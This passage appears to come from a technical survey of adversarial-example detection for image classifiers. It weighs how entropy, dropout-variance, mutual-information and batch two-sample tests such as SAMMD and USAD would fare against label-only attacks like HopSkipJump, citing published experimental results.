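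Separately trained networks would behave differently because their boundaries do not coincide, so a tiny change tailored to one network may barely affect the others. If the attacked network is tied between two classes and four others still give the original class 0.95, the mutual information is 0.11 and the average probability of the original class is 0.86. An operator who returned the class with the highest average probability would therefore still label this image correctly.

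Smith and Gal tested the difference between ambiguity and disagreement using images halfway between two handwritten digits. They made some by blending the pixels, which superimposes the digits. They made others by taking the midpoint in a compressed representation learned by a second network, which gives something that looks like a single, badly written digit. Across 3,000 pairs, entropy was high for both kinds of image. Mutual information was high mainly for the pixel blends, which resemble nothing in the training data.

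A targeted attack's first boundary image is a pixel blend of the original and a real picture of the chosen class, so a run that stops very early may leave an image with high mutual information. As the attack gets closer to the original, the blend fades and causes less disagreement between predictions.

Dropout can also miss disagreement between plausible networks. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, explain that the usual training objective penalises a model for including implausible networks but not for leaving out plausible ones. The sampled networks then tend to be too alike and the uncertainty too low, sometimes severely so. With a different training objective, they found that uncertainty did rise on adversarial images of handwritten digits.

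Smith and Gal found "holes" in a dropout network's uncertainty, regions where the network classified meaningless images with high confidence. A small ensemble of dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of these holes.

### Why entropy can point the wrong way

Smith and Gal also compared the scores on photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet for the two classes and used dropout only in those layers, with 20 runs per image. All the attacks used gradients. The detectors had to separate the adversarial images from clean photographs and from photographs with random noise. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller of two limits on how much an attack could change an image.

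| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only mutual information did better than guessing, and its advantage on the one-step attack disappeared when Smith and Gal counted only images whose label had changed. An AUROC of 0.07 for entropy means that in 93% of pairs, the adversarial photograph had lower entropy than the real photograph of a cat or dog, so the classifier was more confident about the attack.

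Smith and Gal attribute this to what the attacks optimise. An attack that keeps lowering the original class's probability, or raising another's, also lowers the entropy. HopSkipJump instead minimises the distance to the original image. On a classifier with two classes, a fully converged HopSkipJump image would have the highest entropy possible. The poor results for entropy in the table are therefore weak evidence about label-only attacks. If anything, they show that no single entropy threshold suits both kinds of attack. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have caught most images from the two iterative attacks, but it would miss every image whose top two classes are tied.

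### Images beyond the boundary

When the top two classes are exactly tied, only entropy and the two disagreement scores can look ordinary. The maximum probability and the margin can look ordinary only if the image is some distance inside the wrong class. That distance depends on how steeply the probabilities change as the image moves away from the boundary.

The S-shaped curve that PopSkipJump assumes matched almost all the images that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked. With the noise left out, it gives the wrong class a probability of

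$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4su}}$$

where u is how far the image lies past the boundary, as a fraction of the line from the search's starting image to the original, and s is the steepness. At s = 1, the probability climbs from 12% to 88% over a stretch as long as the whole line. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard values around 1 as typical of deep networks, but in their examples the curve for a CIFAR-10 picture was closer to a sudden step than the curve for a handwritten digit.

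Only the product of s and u matters. The values below follow from the formula if the two leading classes share all the probability.

| s × u | Wrong class's probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Steepness alone cannot make a classifier look confident on a fully converged HopSkipJump image. On ImageNet, the last binary search leaves u at no more than about 1/58,000,000, so the steepness s would have to be about 16 million for the wrong class to reach even a probability of 0.75. On CIFAR-10, where the search stops at about 1/170,000, s would have to be about 47,000. At either value, the classifier's output would be practically a step function.

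Uncertainty falls when an attack stops further past the boundary. When Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier that used random votes, they stopped the search at an interval of 0.01. For an image at the far end of that interval, the probability of the wrong class is only 0.51 at s = 1, but 0.88 at s = 50. ADBA can stop even further past the boundary. In the earlier example, where it kept a change of 0.30 with the boundary at 0.21, 30% of the line lay past the boundary. The wrong class would have a probability of 0.77 at s = 1 and 0.99 at s = 4, where no score computed from the class probabilities would flag the image.

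HopSkipJump itself could leave such an image only if someone cut the run short between the outward step and the search that follows it.

### Rounding to whole numbers

Rounding may break a tie between classes when the attacker saves the image. *DMS* (2024), which studies attacks whose images have to work after saving, notes that this loss of precision affects how often they succeed. The problem is worst for very small changes, where *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, says the effect "cannot be ignored". That paper counts an attack as successful only if the rounded image still works.

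Rounding to the nearest whole number moves each value by up to half a step in either direction. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the typical error is 1/√12 of a step, which is about 0.29/255 ≈ 0.0011 on the scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the square root of the number of values gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.44 for an ImageNet picture and 0.063 for a CIFAR-10 picture. HopSkipJump's median distances after 20,000 queries were 0.84 and 0.13, so rounding adds a change about half as long as the attack's own. Some software cuts off the decimals instead, which doubles the length to 0.88 on ImageNet.

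If an image sits exactly on a flat boundary, rounding its pixel values would return it to the original label about half the time. An attacker who needs the saved file to be misclassified therefore needs an image slightly inside the wrong class.

The margin can be very small, though, because rounding errors, like HopSkipJump's random offsets, run almost parallel to the boundary. Their component along the normal is typically just 0.0011, the same as the error in a single pixel value. An image 0.0026 inside the boundary would keep its wrong label after rounding in about 99% of cases.

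To convert this into probabilities, suppose the original class starts at 0.99 and the wrong class at 0.01, and the original class's lead in raw scores shrinks evenly to zero over the median distance. At 0.0026 past the boundary, the wrong class would have a probability of 0.504 on ImageNet and 0.523 on CIFAR-10, and a margin detector would flag both images. If the lead changed ten times as fast near the boundary, the probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.72. The CIFAR-10 image would then have a top-two margin of 0.43, and a detector with its threshold set to accept ambiguous clean images might miss it.

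So rounding can help an image look confident, but only on a steep classifier, and more so for small images than for large ones.

### What the number of pixels changes

The five scores depend on the class probabilities and, for dropout variance and mutual information, on how those probabilities differ between versions. They do not depend on d, the number of values in the image. A finished HopSkipJump image is even easier to flag when it is large, for two reasons. The binary search uses a finer tolerance, which leaves the image closer to a tie. The length of the rounding error grows in proportion to √d, but its component along the normal does not grow.

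High dimension could help an attacker indirectly. Estimating directions takes many queries on large images, so attackers have a reason to use methods that save queries, and some of these methods stop inside the wrong class. The low uncertainty would then come from the stopping rule, and an attack with the same rule would produce it on small images too.

Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can easily hide the effect of dimension, because the classes change too. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, but the classifier also has 100 times as many classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. With more classes, more clean images have high entropy, so the detector needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging them. If an entropy detector missed more finished images on ImageNet, the difference in classes alone could explain it. The cat-and-dog classifier also takes large photographs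 but has only two classes, so a tied image would have the maximum entropy however many pixels it had. To isolate the effect of dimension, an experimenter would have to keep the photographs and classes the same and change only the resolution.

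## How uncertainty detectors have performed in experiments

Experiments on these detectors mostly test them against attacks that use the classifier's gradients. The results apply to HopSkipJump only if those attacks also produce images near the decision boundary, and many do not.

### Where an attack stops

In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) attacked a single image with increasingly large changes and measured the classifier's uncertainty each time. Entropy and dropout variance rose at first and were near their peak when the label flipped. With larger changes, the classifier became confident in the wrong label and both scores fell.

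The attack in this test was the basic iterative method, which takes many small gradient steps. It can stop as soon as the label changes or continue until it has used all its steps. Tuna and colleagues ran all the steps because attackers usually prefer confident wrong answers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in much the same way but starts from a random point near the original image. Neither of these methods searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the one-step fast gradient method doesn't either.

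Two other gradient attacks do look for the decision boundary. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, moves the image the shortest distance to it, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the ℓ2 distance from the original image, and its confidence setting controls how far the wrong class must lead in raw score. At a confidence of 0 the wrong class only just wins, while at 10 its probability is above 0.99, even with more than a hundred classes.

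DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack at a confidence of 0 are therefore the closest substitutes for HopSkipJump in these experiments. They are imperfect because both follow exact gradients, while a HopSkipJump image still contains some random noise from poorly estimated directions. This noise should make little difference to a score based on class probabilities, but it could affect a detector that uses the network's hidden layers.

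### Dropout uncertainty in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector, which Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, used dropout variance. Carlini and Wagner ran each image through the network 30 times with dropout on, added up the variances of the class probabilities, and flagged the image if the total exceeded 0.02. For example, an image scores exactly 0.02 if half the runs give two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other half give the reverse.

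On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the images from two simple attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Those images lay just inside the wrong class, so the mild disagreement expected near a boundary was often enough to detect them.

The detector did much worse against adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but their second succeeded 98% of the time. The second attack had to change the images more. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, a typical change of 5 steps out of 255, which was still invisible.

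The extra distance is expected, because an image on the boundary of one network will get its original label back in some dropout runs. An image that has to be misclassified in nearly every run must therefore lie further inside the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. A label-only attack can also adapt to the detector by treating a visible rejection as one more label to avoid.

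### When the classifier is confidently wrong

Later studies were less favourable to uncertainty scores. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the code behind earlier claims, including Smith and Gal's experiment with cats and dogs, in which mutual information had seemed to detect attacks. They found that its code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, let information leak between images in the same batch, and applied softmax twice. With these errors corrected, the detector did no better than guessing, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

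Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Calculating that distribution exactly is impractical, so they compared four approximations, including dropout. Half the test images were clean and half were adversarial. They rejected the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and averaged the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If every attack succeeds and every clean image gets the right label, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

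The table gives the scores against PGD. The attack was set up only to make the label wrong and did not take the uncertainty into account. It is not a label-only attack, because it had full access to the network.

| Approximation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 25% | 32% | 23% |
| Variational inference over weights | 35% | 31% | 20% |
| Variational inference over functions | 39% | 31% | 21% |
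| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63% | 48% | not run |

Most of these scores are far below 50%, so the detectors were mainly rejecting clean images. PGD had given the adversarial images lower uncertainty than the clean ones, even though it wasn't designed to. A second version of the attack, which was also designed to lower uncertainty, reduced the dropout score on CIFAR-10 only from 23% to 20%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate approximation, was the only one to beat random rejection, and only on MNIST. It is also too slow for large networks.

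The one-step attack did not lower uncertainty below that of clean images, and the detectors scored between 62% and 89% against it. These scores overstate the detectors' performance, because the attack often failed. One of the CIFAR-10 networks still labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly, and each of those images counted as a success for the detector if the detector let it through.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, used ten separately trained networks instead of dropout. They attacked one of the ten and asked which scores could tell the successful attacks from the clean originals. The answer depended on the attack:

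- After the one-step attack, the attacked network was less certain than on clean images. Total entropy worked best, and the scores that measure disagreement between networks did worse, which surprised the researchers.
- After PGD, the attacked network was more certain than on clean images, while the average prediction of all ten was slightly less certain. Here the disagreement scores worked best.

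The second result probably occurs because PGD makes one network confidently wrong while the others still favour the original class. A finished HopSkipJump image should instead leave the attacked network with nearly equal probabilities for two classes, which would raise both entropy and disagreement, but Schweighofer and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried flagging images with unusually low entropy. The attacked network's own entropy worked best against PGD when used this way, but they point out that an attacker could easily avoid detection by limiting how far the entropy falls.

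PGD's images end up deep inside the wrong class, so its success against entropy detectors is more relevant to attacks such as ADBA than to HopSkipJump.

### Near and far images in the same experiment

Tuna and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same networks. Besides the uncertainty scores, they used a closeness score to catch images deep inside the wrong class. To compute this score, they trained a second network on clean, noisy and attacked images to predict an image's true class from the first network's last hidden layer. The score is the probability that the second network gives to the first network's answer. It is low when the hidden layer still contains signs of the original class.

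The table gives AUROCs at the larger of two limits on how much the attack could change the image. The last column is for a detector that combines these three scores with two other uncertainty scores.

| Dataset and attack | Dropout variance | Entropy | Closeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| FashionMNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
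| FashionMNIST, PGD | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, dropout variance worked well on images near the boundary and poorly on those far past it. It detected DeepFool's images, which also stop at the boundary, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on all three datasets. These results are some of the best evidence that uncertainty detectors respond to nearness to the boundary.

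CIFAR-10 was an exception to the pattern, since entropy detected PGD better there than the Carlini–Wagner attack. The detector, a logistic regression, may have learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack. The CIFAR-10 classifier was only 81% accurate, so its predictions were probably uncertain for many clean images, and a very confident one might have stood out. Tuna and colleagues do not say whether the regression associated attacks with low or high uncertainty.

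The combined scores are also somewhat inflated, because the closeness network was trained on images from the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. Against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the combined detector scored only 0.72.

A detector can also have the opposite weakness. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) introduced BATER, a detector that does not use the class probabilities. It runs an image four times through a network with random weights and measures how far the outputs of selected hidden layers are from those of training images in the predicted class. If the network labels an image "car", the detector checks whether the image's hidden-layer outputs resemble those of training images of cars.

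Li and colleagues tested BATER on Carlini–Wagner images at several confidence settings, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. On a subset of ImageNet, it detected 15% of the images at a confidence of 0, 90% at 10 and 64% at 20. On CIFAR-10, it detected 61%, nearly 100% and 94% at the same settings. Images near the boundary were therefore the hardest to detect on both datasets, but on MNIST they were slightly easier to detect than the others.

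Some of the improvement at high confidence may come from tuning. Li and colleagues chose different hidden layers for high-confidence and low-confidence images, but an operator would not know in advance which kind to expect. An adaptive version of PGD also reduced BATER's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 0.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though its AUROC was still 0.89.

### Whether larger images are harder to detect

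The next table compares results for the Carlini–Wagner attack at or near the boundary. The first column of results comes from Carlini and Wagner, the second from Tuna and colleagues, and the third from Li and colleagues at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Images | Values per image | Dropout variance, share caught | Dropout variance, AUROC | BATER, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 75% | 0.98 | 97% |
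| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95% | 0.93 | 61% |
| ImageNet subset at 64 × 64 | 12,288 | not tested | not tested | 15% |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

BATER's detection rate falls sharply each time the images get larger. This is consistent with the claim that large images escape detection, but the ImageNet subset also has 143 classes instead of ten, and the network's accuracy on it was 62%, down from 92% on CIFAR-10. A network that often confuses the classes probably also represents the typical member of each class poorly.

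Other detectors in the same experiment followed different patterns. One, which estimates how many independent directions neighbouring points spread across in a hidden layer, caught 8% of the images on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the ImageNet subset, so it improved as the images got larger. Another, which adds random noise and measures how the class scores shift, caught 21%, 59% and 19% on the same datasets. These results suggest that size alone does not make adversarial images harder to detect.

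The results for dropout variance are no clearer. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial images caught rose in one study, while the AUROC fell slightly in the other. The two studies used different networks, and neither tested images with more than 3,072 values.

MNIST also has peculiarities unrelated to its small size. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the pixel values. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a clean digit are nearly always black, and the attacks had changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared. A second detector measured how typical an image's activations in the last hidden layer were for its predicted class. It also worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals.

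The strongest evidence that attacks on large images can be detected comes from a trained detector, not an uncertainty score. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) used CLIP and ImageNet images at the full 224 × 224 pixels. Three small networks take CLIP's hidden layers as input, and their scores are averaged. If the average is high enough, a separate linear classifier has to confirm the alarm. Wan and Yang trained the three networks on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD images and set the threshold using 50,000 clean images.

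The detector falsely flagged 27 of 100,000 other clean pictures (0.027%). It caught 99.5% to 100% of the successful adversarial images from each of five attack configurations. Having 150,528 values therefore does not by itself make an adversarial image undetectable.

However, those attacks looked for any change of at most 3/255 per value that caused an error, not the smallest one. Such a change can have an ℓ2 distance of up to about 4.6, while HopSkipJump's median on a ResNet-50 was 0.84 after 20,000 queries. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. The results do not show whether VoteAlign would catch a much smaller change that ends at the decision boundary.

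The other detectors in the comparison show that results for one attack may not apply to another. Two of the five attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, use the same search procedure and differ only in the formula they maximise. The CSR detector caught 99% of the APGD-CE images and 19% of the APGD-DLR images, while Defend-CLIP caught 0.1% and 54%, respectively.

A detector's threshold may not work on other kinds of images either. Wan and Yang set the threshold of one detector, GeoLID, to give a 0.5% false-alarm rate on clean ImageNet photographs. At that threshold, it flagged 57% of the clean images in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

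### Attacks that use queries

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested four attacks that query a classifier instead of reading its gradients. All four use the classifier's confidence scores, so they are not label-only attacks. The attacks altered photographs of cats until the classifier labelled them as dogs.

The detector in this study used the image's mixture of broad and fine wave patterns, which an attack can disturb even when the class probabilities look normal. Panebianco and colleagues trained a separate version for each attack, using 150 adversarial images. They also asked 127 people to rate pictures from 0 (unaltered) to 3 (very visibly altered). The table gives the detector's AUROC and the share of ratings that were 0 or 1.

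| Attack | Detector's AUROC | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 9% |

The altered images that people noticed were often different from those the detector caught. More than half of the participants rated images from SimBA, which changes individual pixel values, as very visibly altered, but the detector had trouble catching them. SimBA-DCT changes broad wave patterns, which people seldom noticed, and its images were somewhat easier to detect automatically. The results are not fully comparable, because each value could change by up to 25 steps in the detector's images but only about 13 in the survey's. Participants who had not heard of adversarial examples also rated every kind of image, including unaltered ones, as more visibly altered than other participants did.

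The wave-pattern detector did only about as well as chance against ECLIPSE, an attack that Panebianco and colleagues designed. ECLIPSE stops once the target class has a probability above 0.5, so some of its images may lie close to the boundary and have a small top-two margin. A margin detector might catch images that the wave-pattern detector missed, but the study did not include one.

None of these seven studies tested HopSkipJump or the Boundary Attack. Carlini and Wagner published their paper before either attack existed. Li and colleagues, Tuna and colleagues, and Wan and Yang cite HopSkipJump but tested their detectors only on other attacks. The closest results to those for a finished HopSkipJump image are for the Carlini–Wagner attack at a confidence of 0. For dropout variance, these results cover only images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

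## Statistical tests on batches of images

A batch test examines a group of incoming images together, so it may detect a change too small to stand out in one image. It flags the whole group, not individual images. The operator can set the false-alarm rate in advance, which few single-image detectors allow. But the test works only if a good share of the batch is adversarial, and an attacker may need only one misclassified image.

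### Two-sample tests and permutation thresholds

A two-sample test compares a reference set X of n clean images with a batch Y of m incoming images. It computes a test statistic, T(X, Y), which is a single number that is larger when the two sets differ more. The operator needs a threshold for T, but there is usually no formula for how large T can get by chance.

A permutation test gets the threshold from the images themselves. It pools the two groups, shuffles them, deals them out again into groups of n and m, and recomputes T. If the incoming images are clean, the original grouping is just one more random split, and its T should rarely rank near the top. After R shuffles, the test computes

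$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as the original}}{R + 1}$$

and flags the batch if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With α = 0.05 and R = 100, it flags a batch if no more than four of the 100 shuffles match or exceed the original value.

Suppose each image is reduced to a single number. Four clean images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four incoming images have the values 6, 7, 8 and 9. T is the gap between the two averages, which is 5. There are 70 ways to divide the eight values into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap of 5, so p is 2/70, or 0.029, and the test flags the batch.

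The test is guaranteed to flag a clean batch with probability at most α, whatever the statistic T, the network or the image size, as long as clean incoming images are interchangeable with the reference images. This guarantee does not extend to detecting adversarial batches. The probability of flagging one, called the test's power, depends on whether T is sensitive to what the attack changed.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

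The most common statistic for this purpose is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/b^2}$$

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls. For clean images x and x′ and incoming images y and y′, the squared MMD is

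$$\text{MMD}^2 = E\left[k(x,x') + k(y,y') - 2k(x,y)\right]$$

where E stands for the average over random draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough images it can reveal any difference. With few images it mostly reveals a shift of the average. To see why, take a bandwidth much larger than the distances between images. The kernel is then close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/b², and substituting this into the formula gives

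$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{2}{b^2}\,\|\mu_X - \mu_Y\|^2$$

where μ_X and μ_Y are the averages of the two groups. The spread of each group lowers the similarity within that group and the similarity between groups by amounts that cancel. A narrower kernel does pick up differences in spread, but more weakly.

### Early failures and SAMMD

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test could not distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to how researchers had used the test. They had applied a Gaussian kernel with an untuned bandwidth to raw pixels, where a small adversarial change hardly affects the distance between two different pictures.

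Gao and colleagues proposed SAMMD, which compares the classifier's features instead. These are the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the class scores. The SAMMD kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\right] q(x,y)$$

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The test uses part of the data to tune the kernel for the highest power and runs on the rest. With 500 images per batch and changes of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared, against five gradient-based attacks and Square Attack.

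They also found that the permutation threshold is unreliable when the images are not independent. When they drew both groups from a collection containing four adversarial versions of each photograph, the MMD test produced false positives more often than the chosen 5% of the time. SAMMD therefore replaces shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers.

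A permutation test could also raise a false alarm if a customer uploads 50 nearly identical photographs in a row.

SAMMD still needs large batches. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, its power was 91% with 100 images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. When they compared clean and adversarial batches directly, the spread of the features separated the two clearly, but the MMD values largely overlapped.

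### USAD: spread and sensitivity to noise

USAD, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, replaces the MMD of the features with two other statistics. The first is variance discrepancy, or VD. With f(x) as the features of image x and ℓ as a Gaussian kernel on features, the spread of the clean images is

$$V_X = E\left[\ell(f(x), f(x))\right] - E\left[\ell(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, so the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images. The same formula gives V_Y for the incoming batch, and

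$$\text{VD} = (V_X - V_Y)^2$$

If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.75 and two incoming ones 0.60, the spreads are 0.25 and 0.40, and VD is 0.0225. For a broad kernel, V is proportional to the ordinary variance of the features, which cancels out of the MMD. Because VD squares the difference between the spreads, it responds to batches that are either unusually tightly clustered or unusually spread out.

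The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), compares how the features move when the images receive a little noise. For each image, USAD makes K = 200 copies with random noise of about one step out of 255 per pixel value, and computes the features of every copy. The covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\right)\left(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\right)^{\top}$$

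records how far the features move and in which directions. Here δ_k is the noise in copy k, and f̄_x is the average of the features over all the copies. PCD is then the squared MMD between the two groups of matrices, with a kernel ρ that measures the similarity of two matrices:

$$\text{PCD} = E\left[\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_{x'}) + \rho(\Sigma_y,\Sigma_{y'}) - 2\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_y)\right]$$

Detectors that judge one image at a time also use added noise, but PCD needs no verdict on any single image.

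USAD puts the two statistics into a list, t = (VD, PCD), and computes

$$U = t^{\top} C^{-1}\, t$$

where C is a 2 × 2 matrix that describes how VD and PCD vary, separately and together, across batches of clean images. If they varied independently, U would be the sum of VD² and PCD², each divided by the variance of that statistic. If they tend to rise together, C reduces the double counting. A permutation test sets the threshold for U.

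Zhou and colleagues checked the two parts on a toy classifier with two input values. When they widened the spread of the incoming points but kept their distance from the decision boundary fixed, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they kept the spread fixed and reduced the distance from 0.5 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD hardly changed.

PCD may not detect finished HopSkipJump images, even though they lie on the decision boundary. In a deep network, the last layer sets the boundary, but PCD measures the features before that layer. A tie between two classes does not by itself make those features more sensitive to noise.

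PCD may also respond to the fine pattern that an attack adds to the pixels. Zhou and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 images against three networks and computed the features with a fourth, a ResNet-18. At a change of 4/255, PCD flagged every batch of 50 images. Those images were not tailored to the ResNet-18's boundary, so the signal may come mainly from the pixel pattern. If so, the signal should weaken as the change gets smaller, wherever the image ends up relative to the boundary.

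### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives USAD's power with batches of 50 images, all adversarial, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The column headings give the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18. AutoAttack is a standard combination of three attacks that use gradients and one, Square Attack, that uses scores.

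| Attack | ImageNet: 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | CIFAR-10: 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.748 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.298 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.196 | 0.634 | 0.989 | 0.219 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.640 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Fast gradient method | 0.135 | 0.312 | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.987 |
| PGD | 0.217 | 0.813 | 0.994 | 0.663 | 0.925 | 1.000 |

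USAD detects nearly every ImageNet batch at 4/255, where SAMMD's power is between 0.40 and 0.95. At 1/255, USAD's power ranges from 0.135 to 0.748, depending on the attack.

At the same change per value, the test's power is lower on ImageNet for the fast gradient method and PGD, but higher for AutoAttack at 1/255 and for the Carlini–Wagner attack at 1/255 and 2/255. The results therefore don't consistently show that large images are harder to protect. The same change per value also produces an ℓ2 distance seven times as large in an ImageNet image as in the smaller images.

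A different network on the same ImageNet photographs gives stronger evidence. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. With its features, USAD's power was 1.000 against all five attacks at 1/255. SAMMD improved too, from at most 0.11 with the ResNet-50 to between 0.47 and 0.76. The photographs and the 1,000 classes were the same for both networks, so image size alone cannot explain the weak results with the ResNet-50. (The paper reports a check of the actual false-alarm rate for the two ResNets but not for ViT-B-16, where the evidence for a valid threshold is the theorem alone.)

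The choice of network also affects detection on small images. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, VD alone flagged every PGD batch with the ResNet-18 but only 32% with a 28-layer wide ResNet. PCD made up for most of the loss, and USAD reached 96%.

Small differences in the table are not reliable. For PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD's power is 0.925 in the table but about 0.78 in two later experiments in the same paper that use the same network and batch size. The ImageNet figures average 1,000 repetitions, but all the batches for an attack come from a pool of only 500 adversarial images.

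### What this implies for HopSkipJump

Zhou and colleagues tested no label-only attacks, so the nearest comparison is by the size of the change to each image. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues attacked, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance was about 4.3/255 after 5,000 queries and 1.8/255 after 20,000. USAD's power was at least 0.966 at 4/255, and between 0.312 and 0.998 at 2/255. Judging by size alone, a batch of images from 5,000-query attacks would almost certainly raise an alarm, while a batch from 20,000-query attacks might not.

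This is only a rough guide. The figure for HopSkipJump is a median, so half the images in a batch would have changed less, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave every image the same limit. Statistical power also depends heavily on the kind of attack, varying by a factor of three at 2/255. PGD pushes an image far into the wrong class, while HopSkipJump stops at the boundary, so the two could change the features differently.

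The ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump makes smaller changes than any in the table. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, while the attack's median distance after 20,000 queries is 0.84. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks with ℓ2 limits between 0.19 and 0.41, and USAD's detection was close to perfect at limits of about 0.25 and above. HopSkipJump's median distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.21 after 5,000 queries, which is within the tested range, and 0.13 after 20,000, which is below it.

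One experiment comes closer to a finished HopSkipJump image. Zhou and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at a confidence of 0, so the wrong class had to win only barely, and added a term to the attack's objective to help it evade the detector. The average ℓ2 distance was 0.072, a typical change of a third of a step. USAD still flagged 44.8% of the batches of 50 images, about nine times the false-alarm rate.

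USAD might do better against HopSkipJump, which makes larger changes and has no gradients to help it evade the detector. However, saving the images as ordinary files would round away most of a change of 0.072, so the experiment applies only to images that stay in the computer's memory.

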